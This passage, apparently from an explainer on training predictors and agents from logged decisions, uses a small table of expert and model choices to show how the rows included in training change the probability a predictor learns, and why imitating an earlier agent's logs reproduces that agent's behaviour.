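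|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 500 | 500 |
| Expert | Model | 500 | 500 |
| Model | Model | 500 | 250 |

A predictor trained on the first two rows will learn that a box marked as the model's choice always contains the prize. If it trains on the first and third rows, it will learn the correct probability of 50%. If it trains on all three, it will learn 75%. The mark is useful only if it is accurate and the training data includes what happened after the model's own choices.

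Companies that have already deployed agents may have such records, so they might not need to collect new ones. The records are suitable only if the earlier agent had no relevant information that the new one lacks. The new agent could learn from them what tends to follow an uninformed choice, but not what an expert would have done next. A model that only imitated the marked actions would therefore learn to behave like the earlier agent.
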